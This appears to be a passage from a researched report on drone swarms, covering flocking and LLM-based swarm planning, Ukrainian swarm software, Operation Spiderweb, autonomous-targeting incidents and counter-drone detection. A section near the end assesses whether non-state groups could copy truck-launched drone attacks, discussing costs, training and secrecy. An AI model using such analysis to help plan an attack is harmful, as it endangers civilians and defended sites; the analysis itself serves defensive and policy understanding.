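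Choi and colleagues kept Reynolds's separation and cohesion rules but deliberately left out alignment, in which each follower matches the average heading of its neighbours. If the leader turns sharply, a follower using that rule will mostly copy other followers that have not turned yet, and the group may lose the leader.

In a simulated forest, a group of five reached its goal in 72% of trials, compared with 5% to 31% for three earlier methods using the same lidar data. Larger groups did worse, and success fell to 46% with ten followers and gaps of 5 metres between obstacles. The lidar covers very little below the horizontal, so the drones stay at similar heights to keep one another in view and spread out sideways. With ten followers, the group was 4.6 metres wide. Five real drones also completed flights indoors and outdoors, including one through a patch of short forest. Each real result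 comes from a single trial, so there is not yet a real-world success rate to compare with the 72%.

*LEARN* (2025) used even smaller hardware, six Crazyflie drones about 10 centimetres across, and ran everything on board, including the learned flight policy. Tested one at a time, the drones flew reliably through 20-centimetre gaps. Unlike Choi's drones, they communicate.

### Language models as swarm planners

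Flocking rules and flight policies let a group move without collisions, but a person or program still has to turn a goal such as "search this field" into destinations. Several research teams have used large language models for this.

The most direct approach is to have the model command the drones while they fly. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of ten simulated drones. The user types a mission, and the model looks up which drones are available, reads their positions and batteries, and issues commands such as take off, go to a point or land. It uses the results to choose its next commands, with no person involved until the mission ends. Each model attempted each mission ten times.

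GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, covered a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres in all ten runs when it could call a planning program that worked out where each drone should go. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of runs; it often got its drones to the right places but failed to land them all and switch them off. Forming a star was harder, partly because the researchers assigned drones to distant places so that their paths would cross. GPT-5.2 did best, succeeding in 60% of runs, and had three collisions in ten runs. In a third mission, the drones had to read humidity and temperature sensors, and the model had to apply a simple threshold to decide whether to water a field. GPT-5.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%.

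These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available, so failure rates are probably lower now. The division of labour between the language model and a conventional controller is likely to last longer. In *SkySim* (2026), also a simulation, Google's Gemini turned requests such as "form a sphere" into correct coordinates for 3, 10 and 30 drones in every test. Planning for 30 drones took about 50 seconds, far too slow to prevent a collision, so a conventional controller kept the drones apart as they moved.

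*CommandSwarm*, whose plan-checking program was described earlier, takes spoken orders. It translates an order into English in about four seconds, and then a small language model trained on 2,063 examples writes the plan. On 50 test commands, the checking program accepted 72% of the plans when the model's instructions included no worked examples, and 98% when they included two. An accepted plan contains only permitted actions, but it may still be the wrong plan for the order. The robots that carried out the plans were simulated too.

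In *GenSwarm* (2025), language models write a control program for the whole group, test it in simulation and load it onto real robots, then revise it using feedback. In the system that Iannoli and colleagues built, one language model commands every drone, so cutting off that central controller would leave the drones without further orders. GenSwarm's robots may no longer need the model once the program is loaded, so cutting it off might not stop them.

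### What still limits a swarm

Position drift remains a problem, although learned flight has reduced it. Zhang and colleagues compared drones that estimated their position from camera images with drones that made no explicit estimate. Those that estimated their position crashed more often, especially at higher speeds, because their estimates drifted and they hit obstacles such as trees. A drone can evidently avoid a tree without knowing its own position, but it still needs that information to reach a particular address or stay in formation. In *Robust and Efficient Trajectory Planning for Formation Flight in Dense Environments* (2022), palm-sized drones had to take off from known positions and then correct their drift by measuring the distances between them with short-range radio.

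Radio capacity limits how many drones can share their planned paths. If every drone listens to every other, ten drones receive 90 paths in total each round, and 1,000 drones receive 999,000. Zhou and colleagues reduce the computing by having each drone ignore paths too far away to matter, but the drones still have to transmit them. Choi's drones, which coordinated without radio, could not reliably detect one another beyond about 10 metres. Each tracked at most six neighbours, because tracking more would have overloaded its computer for little benefit. Reynolds noted that real birds seem to get by with even fewer, perhaps two or three, in flocks that never become too full for more birds to join.

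Short battery life limits how far a drone can travel at low speed. A small armed drone with the usual 15 minutes of power covers 1.8 kilometres at 2 metres per second. At 20 metres per second it would cover 18 kilometres if the battery lasted as long, which it probably would not. A drone that carries a lidar and a powerful computer can also carry less of anything else.

Weather has received too little attention. Iannoli and colleagues simulated clear, stable conditions. Choi and colleagues chose lidar partly because cameras work less well in glare, shadow and darkness, but rain and fog scatter lidar's laser light. A successful flight on a calm day is weak evidence that a swarm could fly on a windy night.

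The surroundings may also change during the flight. Zhou and colleagues left moving obstacles out of their 2021 system because software could not detect them and predict their movement well enough. This limit is weakening, since Zhang's drones avoided a swinging obstacle and flew through a closing gate, although they had trained only with stationary obstacles.

In these experiments, nobody was trying to stop the drones. Jamming would do little to the coordination among Choi's drones, because they have no radio link. But only the leader knows the route, so if a defender brought it down, the followers would probably stay close to one another without a route to follow. The designers could give every drone the route, but they would then have to send all of them an update whenever it changed.

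## Drone groups in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam and shoot at each other's drones every day, so a drone group that works there has passed a harder test than any flight through a forest. Commentators have used the word "swarm" for small groups of drones whose software divides an attack among them. They have also used it for Operation Spiderweb, the raid of 1 June 2025 in which Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched drones from trucks parked a few kilometres from Russian air bases. Spiderweb is by far the more famous, but it needed almost none of the coordination that makes a group of drones a swarm.

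### What the drones decide and what the operator decides

The best-documented groups run on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the usual group as one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, with a crew of an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets a zone for the drones to search. The reconnaissance drone sends back video with targets marked, and the operator then orders a strike or calls off the mission.

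The drones decide for themselves how to carry out that order. They settle which one attacks first and adjust if, say, one drone's battery runs low, according to Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing as developers of the software in *NATO Drones*, say that it determines which drone is best placed to continue from its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator may not even know which drone carried out the task, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

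A person decides where to look and whether to attack, and the drones decide which of them goes and when. This is close to the arrangement in the 2020 UN study, in which robots divide up an attack that a person has authorised. With three drones, it barely meets this report's definition of a swarm. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, speaking to the defence publisher Janes as Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, defined swarming more strictly, as coordinating several drones to strike a target without operator involvement. Swarmer's system would not meet that definition, because its operator is involved at every important point.

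The groups also have no defences and cannot dodge when shot at. Coordination helps them divide the work but does little to keep any one drone from being shot down.

### How many drones, and how often

According to the DeepLearning.AI item, Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones, but had successfully tested it with only 25 and was preparing a test with 100. Serhii Kupriienko, the company's founder, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 or more, but that the numbers in practice were lower. He attributed this more to physical preparation than to software, because each drone needs a team. Even with better software, people still have to carry each drone to the launch site and prepare it.

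Radio capacity has also limited drone groups. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the networks. Larger groups would make this worse, because if every drone listens to every other, going from three drones to 25 multiplies the traffic by 100.

Counts of how often soldiers have used the software vary widely. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) in September 2025 that they had carried out more than 70,000 operations with it. Euromaidan Press reported 82,000 by mid-October, and a year later Fink and Westlake reported more than 100,000 since April 2024. The Wall Street Journal's much smaller figure of more than a hundred, mentioned earlier, covers a single unit over one year, according to TechUkraine's *How Ukraine is Using Autonomous Drone Swarms in Combat* (2025).

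Both counts could be right. Seventy thousand operations in 17 months is more than 130 a day, while a hundred in a year is about two a week. The most likely explanation is that the company counts every mission its software supports, including flights by one drone, whereas the newspaper counted only attacks by groups. This is a guess, because the company doesn't break down its totals. Those totals also grew unevenly, by about 12,000 in roughly a month in autumn 2025 and then by some 18,000 in almost a year, so "more than 100,000" may be an old round number. The newspaper's count is more useful for judging swarms, even though it covers only one unit. The company's count is better evidence of whether the software survives jamming, because Fink and Westlake report that many of the missions took place without satellite navigation.

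Outside analysts agree that drone groups are used on a small scale in Ukraine. Those cited by Straight Arrow News call this the first known routine use of swarming in combat. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that nobody has used swarms "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Both assessments can be true, because a few crews can use swarms routinely while most pilots still fly one drone at a time.

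The newest official report, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), describes a system for delivering cargo with groups of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system, though the ministry does not say how many it made before.

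This may not be a swarm, because the ministry describes a central system that plans routes and does not mention drones reacting to one another. The technology is still valuable to an army short of pilots. The ministry also overstates the drones' resistance to electronic warfare by calling them invulnerable. It attributes that resistance to secure communications, and the operator needs a working link for the manual part of the flight.

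### American interest in Ukrainian software

The United States wants this experience, but public sources show partnerships more clearly than purchases. *Pentagon Partners with Ukrainian Firm for AI-Driven Drone Swarm Technology* (2026), which the OECD's monitor added in July 2026, describes the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program working with Swarmer and an American company, Powerus, to let one operator control several drones. It gives no price. Later that month, РБК-Україна's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* (2026) reported that Swarmer would integrate its swarm control software with SpatialCore, an American platform. According to the headline, the experience of Ukrainian drones will be used to train AI for the United States.

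Part of the motive is that the US is behind in drone production. It has admitted that it makes millions fewer military drones a year than Ukraine, according to *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In September 2026, Swarmer signed a deal to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of unmanned ground vehicles, for $224 million, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Swarmer купує українського розробника наземних дронів Ratel Robotics за 224 млн дол* (2026), which already describes Swarmer as an American company. The price is the largest sum in these reports. If the deal goes through, Swarmer, which has coordinated aircraft in combat, will also make ground robots.

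### Five drones and one button

Swarmer's missions happen out of public view, but Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson watched a rival system operate on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian-language retelling of her August article, describes five small quadcopters rising from a field of young corn and forming a V. A working British tank from the Cold War stood at the other end of the field. Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone software company Auterion, had bought it online for a little over $100,000.

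The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera on a handheld screen and selected five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. He then lifted a safety cover and pressed a single button, after which the drones flew themselves. Each stayed locked on its own patch and would have followed it if the tank had moved. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, flew about 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another.

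The button started terminal guidance in five drones at once. A person had already chosen the target and the spot each drone should hit, which left the drones little to decide. Flying in a V takes some coordination, but once each drone had its own aiming point, it could have finished the attack without any information about the others. The demonstration is better evidence that drones can save labour than that they can act as an intelligent swarm, since one person did the work of five pilots. It also shows that jamming can come too late. At 20 metres per second, the speed of the fastest forest flight described earlier, a drone covers 200 metres in ten seconds, and cutting the operator's radio link during that time would achieve nothing.

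Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with software that helps identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he was unable to comment. Each of these drones flew alone. Auterion's first group attack with live explosives took place on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, where one operator sent three drones against three inflatable tanks. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports the company's claim that no commercial provider had done this before with small, expendable drones. Auterion has since controlled two groups of 11 drones at the same time.

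The Florida attack was part of the launch of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous swarms with 27 selected companies. In the June round, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, and human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg that the software had probably reverted to its earlier training to spot white Toyota pickups in a desert. The same official said that the Pentagon had yet to find one company that could do everything it needed, and that giving combat drones enough computing power for AI was still hard.

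Human approval worked as a safeguard in that trial. An attacker who left it out would have hit the Chevrolets, which a terrorist might accept.

### Drones that choose their own target

A Swedish test went further in letting software choose its target, though it involved only one drone. The test took place in January, and the press reported it in September 2026. It used ALMA, a cheap attack drone that BAE Systems Bofors is developing with AI from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. A pilot with a continuous link to the drone stood by but did not intervene.

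The software chose the target within limits that people had set. Someone pressed a button to begin, and according to the headline of Amir's (2026) *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn. First-hand detail is limited. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes the demonstration only in general terms, as onboard software that picks targets according to mission needs.

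Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. InternetUA cites the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can detect and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. A radar can be located by its transmissions, but a parked vehicle has to be recognised by its appearance. The Swedish test shows that a small aircraft can now carry the computer needed to recognise vehicles this way.

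*Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (24 Канал, 2026) also reports Scaleout's claim that a model trained in the desert can learn to work in a city within a day, using new data from its sensors. This gives some support to the idea that new software can change a machine's abilities overnight, which earlier had little evidence behind it. But the company is describing its own product, and the white pickups show what can go wrong when a model is used in unfamiliar surroundings.

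Ukraine says that Russia has already used such a weapon. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Drawing on a New York Times report, Staples writes in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) that onboard AI had picked out propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed them. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, but they found a small Nvidia computer of a kind hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), they also examined the remains of drones from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

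The missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end of the flight. It is weaker evidence about how the software made its choice, and a person had evidently sent the drone to that petrol station. If the Ukrainian account is right, this was an AI incident under the OECD's definition, though it involved a single drone and not a swarm. The drone failed at its task but three people still died, so inaccurate drones can also endanger people who live near a target.

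Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has made a similar claim about Ukrainian drones, with much weaker evidence. He says that in one test, drones flew to the front, then searched an area and attacked by themselves. AI Directory, which summarises a New Scientist report, says there was no video of what they hit. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team inferred the rest. Small Wars Journal calls the test a one-off and says Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

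### Operation Spiderweb

Spiderweb took one year, six months and nine days to prepare, according to Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the SBU, who spoke to journalists (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The SBU built special drones and hid them in prefabricated mobile homes, which trucks carried across Russia. Agents inside Russia bought the vehicles, planned the routes and hired drivers who did not know what they were carrying, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Forces News. The SBU secretly screened the drivers for connections to Russia's security services.

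On the day of the attack, five trucks stopped near five bases across five time zones. One base, Belaya in eastern Siberia, is about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. Operators opened the launch cabins remotely, and 117 drones took off. According to a commentary by NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the launch sites were within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. Drones of this type can fly little farther than that, so the trucks had to carry them nearly all the way.

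Accounts differ on the number of drones and pilots. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that there were 117 drones, each with its own operator, according to C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb devastates Russian airfields with drone strikes*. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, says that Ukraine smuggled in about 150. Both can be right if some drones never took off. The number of pilots is harder to reconcile. Four days after the attack, American University's *Ukraine's Operation Spider Web upended traditional rules of war* (2025) suggested that a dozen could have worked in parallel. Each would then have had to fly about ten drones, one after another, but Forces News later reported that all 117 took off simultaneously. Zelensky's figure of one pilot per drone is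 therefore more likely, although a president has reasons to emphasize his pilots' skill.

Onboard software had a supporting role. According to a second Janes analysis, footage that Ukraine released shows ordinary autopilot software, which can fly a drone along a programmed route and send its data to distant pilots over mobile phone networks. Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control near their targets. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) reports that CSIS considers it likely that AI was critical in training software that could suggest where to strike and guide a drone to its target if the pilot's connection failed. Neither account establishes that any drone had to use this backup guidance.

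Spiderweb was a mass raid under this report's definitions, although RUSI calls it "swarm-like". People coordinated the drones in advance, and no published account describes the drones adjusting to one another. If a Russian guard had shot one down, the others would have had no way to respond to the loss unless their pilots told each other.

Ukraine and Russia still disagree about the losses from Operation Spiderweb. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* reports that by the first anniversary, Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged and $7 billion in losses, while Russia admitted losing 11 aircraft and put the damage at $26 million. The aircraft counts are closer than they look, because Ukraine's 41 includes damaged planes. Stars and Stripes reports that Ukrainian security officials counted 12 destroyed, one more than Russia admits.

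Satellite images support part of this. Radar images from the American company Umbra Space confirmed the destruction of several Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers at Belaya, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukraine also said it had hit A-50 radar planes at the Ivanovo base. These planes matter a great deal because Russia has so few. Xataka On's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* reports that videos show drones hitting them but no conclusive image shows them destroyed, and Forces News also treats the damage as unconfirmed. None of these analyses gives a total from the images, so they neither prove nor disprove the figure of 41.

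Even the low count of twelve aircraft for 117 drones is remarkable, at about one aircraft for every ten drones. The targets were long-range bombers that take years to replace, and Russia had parked them thousands of kilometres from the front.

### What a nearby launch does to the warning time

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone launched from one of the trucks would have needed three to six minutes to reach the air base it was targeting. Flying to Belaya from Ukraine at that speed, if it had the range, would have taken 43 hours, nearly all of them over Russian territory, where radars and air defence crews would have had many chances to detect it. The flight was short because the trucks had carried the drones close to the bases, and a more intelligent drone launched from the same place would not have arrived sooner.

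The simultaneous launch also removed the chance for the first base attacked to warn the others. Any alert among the five bases in Spiderweb would have arrived when the drones were already in the air. The guards were probably not expecting an attack either, because, as NIDS points out, Russia had reason to consider bases so far from the border beyond the reach of a direct threat.

Better radar at each base would have given Russia a few more minutes of warning at most. Russia had far more time to detect the operation in the 18 months before the launch, when an investigator might have questioned the purchases, border crossings and truck journeys. Russia's security services missed all of these, although the SBU ran the operation from a site right next to one of their offices, according to Zelensky.

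Swarmer's groups pose a different problem. They take off from Ukrainian positions near a front line where the enemy is already watching the sky, and coordination lets a small crew make better use of a few aircraft. A defender prepared for one of these threats may not be ready for the other. An attacker could combine the two by putting drones with software like Auterion's into a truck, but nobody is known to have done so.

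### Could a group without a state do this?

States or their contractors carried out all these operations. Any judgement about whether terrorists or criminals could do the same has to start from what the operations required, which included more than software.

Supplying such an attack would be harder for a private group than the price of the drones suggests. Choussat gives a price of $500 for a wartime attack drone, so 117 would cost $58,500, and a computer like the one found in Zaporizhzhia would add a few hundred dollars to each. But the SBU could draw on a national industry that Euromaidan Press values at $2.8 billion, and on a government's stock of explosives. A private group would have to buy, steal or make its explosives, and police watch for all three. A group already living in the target country would not have to smuggle anything across a border, which may give it one advantage over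 the SBU.

Training is a bigger obstacle. Forces News describes Spiderweb's pilots as some of Ukraine's best, with combat experience, and says they flew all day for months to build endurance. Wars produce many such pilots, and some armed groups have fought in wars, but a small cell elsewhere would need somewhere to practise unnoticed.

Better software could eventually remove much of this obstacle, though Swarmer's has done less than its advertising implies. Defense One reports that it cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three. Missions usually use three drones, so that is still one person per drone, the same ratio that Zelensky gave for Spiderweb. In Auterion's demonstration, one operator directed five drones, and at that rate 24 people could direct 117. Both products are made for armed forces, at least seven of which are Auterion customers. A terrorist could not simply order a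 copy, but might steal one or write a cruder version from published research.

The need for secrecy probably limits the size of an attack more than anything else. The SBU kept a large plan secret for a year and a half by using unwitting drivers and professional handlers, and it got its people home afterwards. Every extra pilot, driver or supplier might talk or make a mistake. A group can reduce that risk by planning a smaller attack, but a smaller attack is also less destructive.

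A small attack from a hidden site is therefore realistic. Unknown attackers had already sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian base in Syria in 2018, and criminals have flown dozens at an FBI team, so attackers can already launch enough drones. Spiderweb publicly demonstrated that an ordinary truck can bring them within minutes of a guarded target. There is much weaker evidence that a private group could attack several places at once with a hundred armed drones, because only a state has done so. No private group is known to have used drones that coordinate among themselves, and a group that can launch drones from a hidden truck has little reason to wait for that technology.

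The need for training is the obstacle most likely to shrink. In 2025, Ukraine needed months of practice and, according to its president, one pilot for each drone. A year later, an operator in a Maryland cornfield aimed five drones by pressing one button.

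## Unidentified drones over Langley Air Force Base and the problem of detection

Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia night after night in December 2023, eighteen months before Ukraine launched drones from trucks beside Russian airfields. The United States has never publicly said who sent the drones over Langley, which houses F-22 stealth fighters and helps protect Washington. Base staff first saw them on the evening of 6 December, according to the official statement in The War Zone's *Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks*. More came throughout the month, in varying numbers, sizes and configurations, and none seemed hostile. The Wall Street Journal later counted 17 days of flights, according to Task & Purpose's *Drones swarmed a military base for days*.

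General Mark Kelly of the Air Force, who gave the fullest public description, estimated that the first drone was about 20 feet (6 metres) long and flew at more than 100 miles an hour, 3,000 to 4,000 feet up. According to The Jerusalem Post, a dozen more followed one by one, sounding "like a parade of lawn mowers".

Anyone judging size by eye at night has to guess the distance. An aircraft 6 metres long and 1,000 metres away looks the same size as a 60-centimetre drone 100 metres away. The difference matters for attribution, because many hobbyists own a 60-centimetre drone and very few own a 6-metre one. A mistake about distance would also distort estimates of speed and altitude.

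The publicly known response was mostly surveillance. Around 12 December, plane spotters tracked what looked like F-16 fighters on patrol, supported by tankers. On 18 and 19 December, a NASA WB-57F plane, which can carry cameras to high altitude, circled Langley. NASA said the plane had come east to photograph a returning SpaceX capsule and had provided "additional imaging support" in Virginia. Nobody has said publicly what the images showed.

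Ten months later, General Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of North American airspace, could give reporters only "roughly the number and roughly the altitude". In The War Zone's *Here’s What NORAD’s Commander Just Told Us*, he says he did not know whether anyone had tracked the drones to where they landed, or whether they could have come from a ship. He was confident that they were drones and knew of no foreign connection. The base had therefore detected something for over two weeks without identifying who was responsible. It is also unclear whether this was a swarm, because drones arriving one by one could each have followed a separate route.

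### Sightings in New Jersey and Copenhagen

A year after Langley, thousands of people in New Jersey and neighbouring states reported seeing drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads, according to a joint federal statement reported by Good Morning America. The agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

Investigators reached this conclusion partly by comparing the reported sightings with the recorded tracks of crewed aircraft. Officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024) that many matched, and that no electronic sensor had confirmed any of the visual reports. Transportation Security Administration slides, which Reason obtained, trace three alleged drone incidents to normal air traffic, including one near a nuclear plant. They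 also suggest that a "drone" spraying mist was a small aeroplane with condensation at its wing tips.

Some of the objects were probably drones. According to Flying magazine, the new administration said in January 2025 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised many of them for research, but the FAA has not confirmed this. The magazine also reports that sightings fell when the FAA banned drone flights and rose when the bans ended. The bans did not affect the airliners and stars that people can mistake for drones, so either some sightings were of drones or people looked up less once they knew about the bans.

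Europe had a more expensive version of the same problem. On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for hours. Police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over it, and that officials had decided against shooting them down because the airport was full of passengers (Associated Press, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*, 2025). Over the following week, sightings also closed airports in Billund and Aalborg in Denmark and Oslo in Norway. *Drones over Denmark* (Szymański, 2025) records others that week in Germany, Sweden and Finland, and at Denmark's main air force base.

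Danish police then investigated for nine months and found no evidence proving that the objects over Copenhagen were drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). They could not rule out drones either (McNabb, 2026, *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown*). The skilled pilot suspected on the first day may never have existed. This does not mean that closing the airport was a mistake, because whoever had to decide that night could not wait nine months for the findings.

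### Five flights or sixty at Barksdale

The most important American case of 2026 was at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where B-52 bombers stand mostly in the open. The United States had just gone to war with Iran, and B-52s were taking part. On 9 March the base ordered people to take shelter after a report of a drone, and more incursions followed that week.

*'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted* (Margolin and Katersky, 2026) describes a confidential briefing document that reported waves of 12 to 15 drones over the flight line and other sensitive areas for about four hours a day. The drones resisted jamming, used long-range control links and did not transmit like commercial models. Analysts judged that they were custom-built. The drones also flew with their lights on, which suggested to the analysts that someone was testing how the base would react.

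The official public account gives much less detail. Air Force Global Strike Command's *FACT CHECK* criticises "inaccurate and incomplete reporting" but states only that there were several incursions, varying in duration and number of drones. Senator Bill Cassidy told reporters after an unclassified briefing on 27 March that there had been five unauthorised flights, one by a hobbyist and four of unclear origin. According to DroneXL (2026), he added that officials had recovered two drones but were unsure whether they were connected to the incursions.

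These counts can be reconciled if Cassidy's briefers counted each day's activity as one flight, because the leaked document covers seven days and records drones on five of them. But then a single hobbyist would be responsible for one day's wave of custom-built drones, which is hard to believe. The document could also be wrong about the number of drones. DroneXL cautions that apparent evasion may be ordinary flying or a sensor artefact. If one wave of at least 12 drones flew on each of the five days, there were at least 60 flights, so the public accounts of the same week differ by a factor of at least 12.

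A later case left even less evidence. On 13 November 2026, American personnel at RAF Lakenheath, a base in England, used counter-drone equipment to repel about six drones. The Financial Times reported that Iran was under suspicion, but neither the United States nor Britain recovered a drone, and nobody knows whether they were armed (Slayton, 2026, *US forces repelled drones at British air base*). Driving a drone away protects the aircraft on the ground, but the defenders lose the best evidence of who sent it.

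### Radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and a shift in frequency shows how fast it is approaching or receding. Radar works in darkness and does not need the drone to transmit anything.

Its main weakness against drones is that small objects return faint echoes. The radar range equation gives the greatest distance R at which a radar can detect an object:

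R = ⁴√[ P × G² × λ² × σ ÷ ((4π)³ × S) ]

P is the transmitted power, G measures how tightly the antenna concentrates its beam, λ is the wavelength and S is the weakest echo the receiver can detect. The radar cross-section, σ, measures how much energy the object reflects, which depends on its shape, material and angle as well as its size. The fourth root appears because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, and each trip weakens it by the square of the distance.

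Suppose that an airliner has a radar cross-section of 100 square metres and a small drone has one of 0.01 square metres, one ten-thousandth as much. Everything else in the equation stays the same, so the ratio of the two ranges is

⁴√(0.01 ÷ 100) = ⁴√(1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 ÷ 10

A radar that detects the airliner at 100 kilometres detects the drone at 10. Increasing the radar's power is an inefficient way to extend its range, because doubling the range takes 16 times as much power.

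Real ranges against small drones are often shorter. Wu reports in *Taiwan startup secures military contract for advanced anti-drone systems* that the Taiwanese company Tron Future Tech says its system, which combines radar with radio receivers, detects drones up to 6 kilometres away. That is the manufacturer's figure, and hills, trees and buildings can shorten the range.

Radar also has to distinguish low-flying drones from clutter, the echoes from the ground, vehicles and birds. Operators reduce clutter by filtering out anything slower than a set speed. Setting that speed too high removes hovering drones, while setting it too low leaves many birds on the screen. Guillot said that his command had learned about these settings from the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023. He was confident of tracking larger drones but wanted better detection of the two smallest classes, which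 fly low enough to be lost in clutter.

Larger drones can also go undetected. On 1 March 2026, a single jet-powered Iranian Shahed hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). According to the Army's report, as covered in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Officers who served there say commanders knew the port lacked defences against drones, so the cause may have been missing equipment more than the physical limits of radar.

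### Radio receivers and Remote ID

A radio-frequency receiver detects the signals between a drone and its pilot. It can compare them with a library of signals from known models, and several receivers can locate the source of a signal, sometimes including the pilot's position. This makes radio receivers the most useful sensors for working out who is responsible for a drone. Tron's receiver has a range of 5 kilometres, according to Janes.

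The receiver cannot detect a drone that emits no signal or uses a frequency the receiver does not cover. OECD's *Taiwan's Drone Defense System Fails to Counter New AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), a software-generated summary of press reports, says that Taiwan's military system lacks coverage of new Chinese frequency bands and cannot counter drones that navigate by themselves or receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. The lack of electronic detections in New Jersey was therefore weak evidence on its own, much weaker than the matching aircraft tracks.

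Remote ID is a radio signal that identifies a drone to anyone nearby with a receiver. American rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so the receiver usually has to be within about a kilometre. The FAA began enforcing the requirement in March 2024, three months after the Langley flights.

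A hostile pilot is unlikely to obey the Remote ID rule, so Remote ID will rarely expose an attack directly. But it lets guards set aside the drones that broadcast an ID and concentrate on the rest.

### Cameras and microphones

Cameras are better for identifying objects than for detecting them. An ordinary camera records visible light and a thermal camera records heat, and either may show whether an object is a bird, an aeroplane or a drone carrying something. Fog and rain obscure the view of both, and ordinary cameras work poorly in the dark.

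A camera cannot show a wide area and fine detail at once. If it spreads 4,000 pixels across a view 40 degrees wide, a drone 30 centimetres across and a kilometre away spans less than two pixels, too few to identify it. If the camera zooms in to a view 2 degrees wide, the drone spans about 34 pixels, enough to show a rough shape, but the camera now covers only a twentieth of the width. Another sensor has to direct the camera to the drone, so defenders usually pair cameras with radar.

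Microphones can pick up the sound of a drone's rotors or engine, and an array of them can estimate the drone's direction. They are cheap and can detect a drone that sends no radio signals. A small quadcopter is usually audible only within a few hundred metres, and less in wind or traffic, but louder drones can be heard from farther away. If the drones that Kelly said sounded like lawn mowers were really thousands of feet up, an acoustic array at Langley might have detected them, though it would have had trouble separating their sound from the noise of a working airfield.

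### What changes when the drones form a swarm

Drones flying close together can look like one object on radar. A radar beam 2 degrees wide is about 175 metres across at a distance of 5 kilometres. Ten drones spaced a few metres apart fit inside it, and unless the radar can separate them by distance or speed, they appear as a single echo. At 1 kilometre the beam is 35 metres across and the radar may start to show separate drones, but by then the defender has already had to choose a response.

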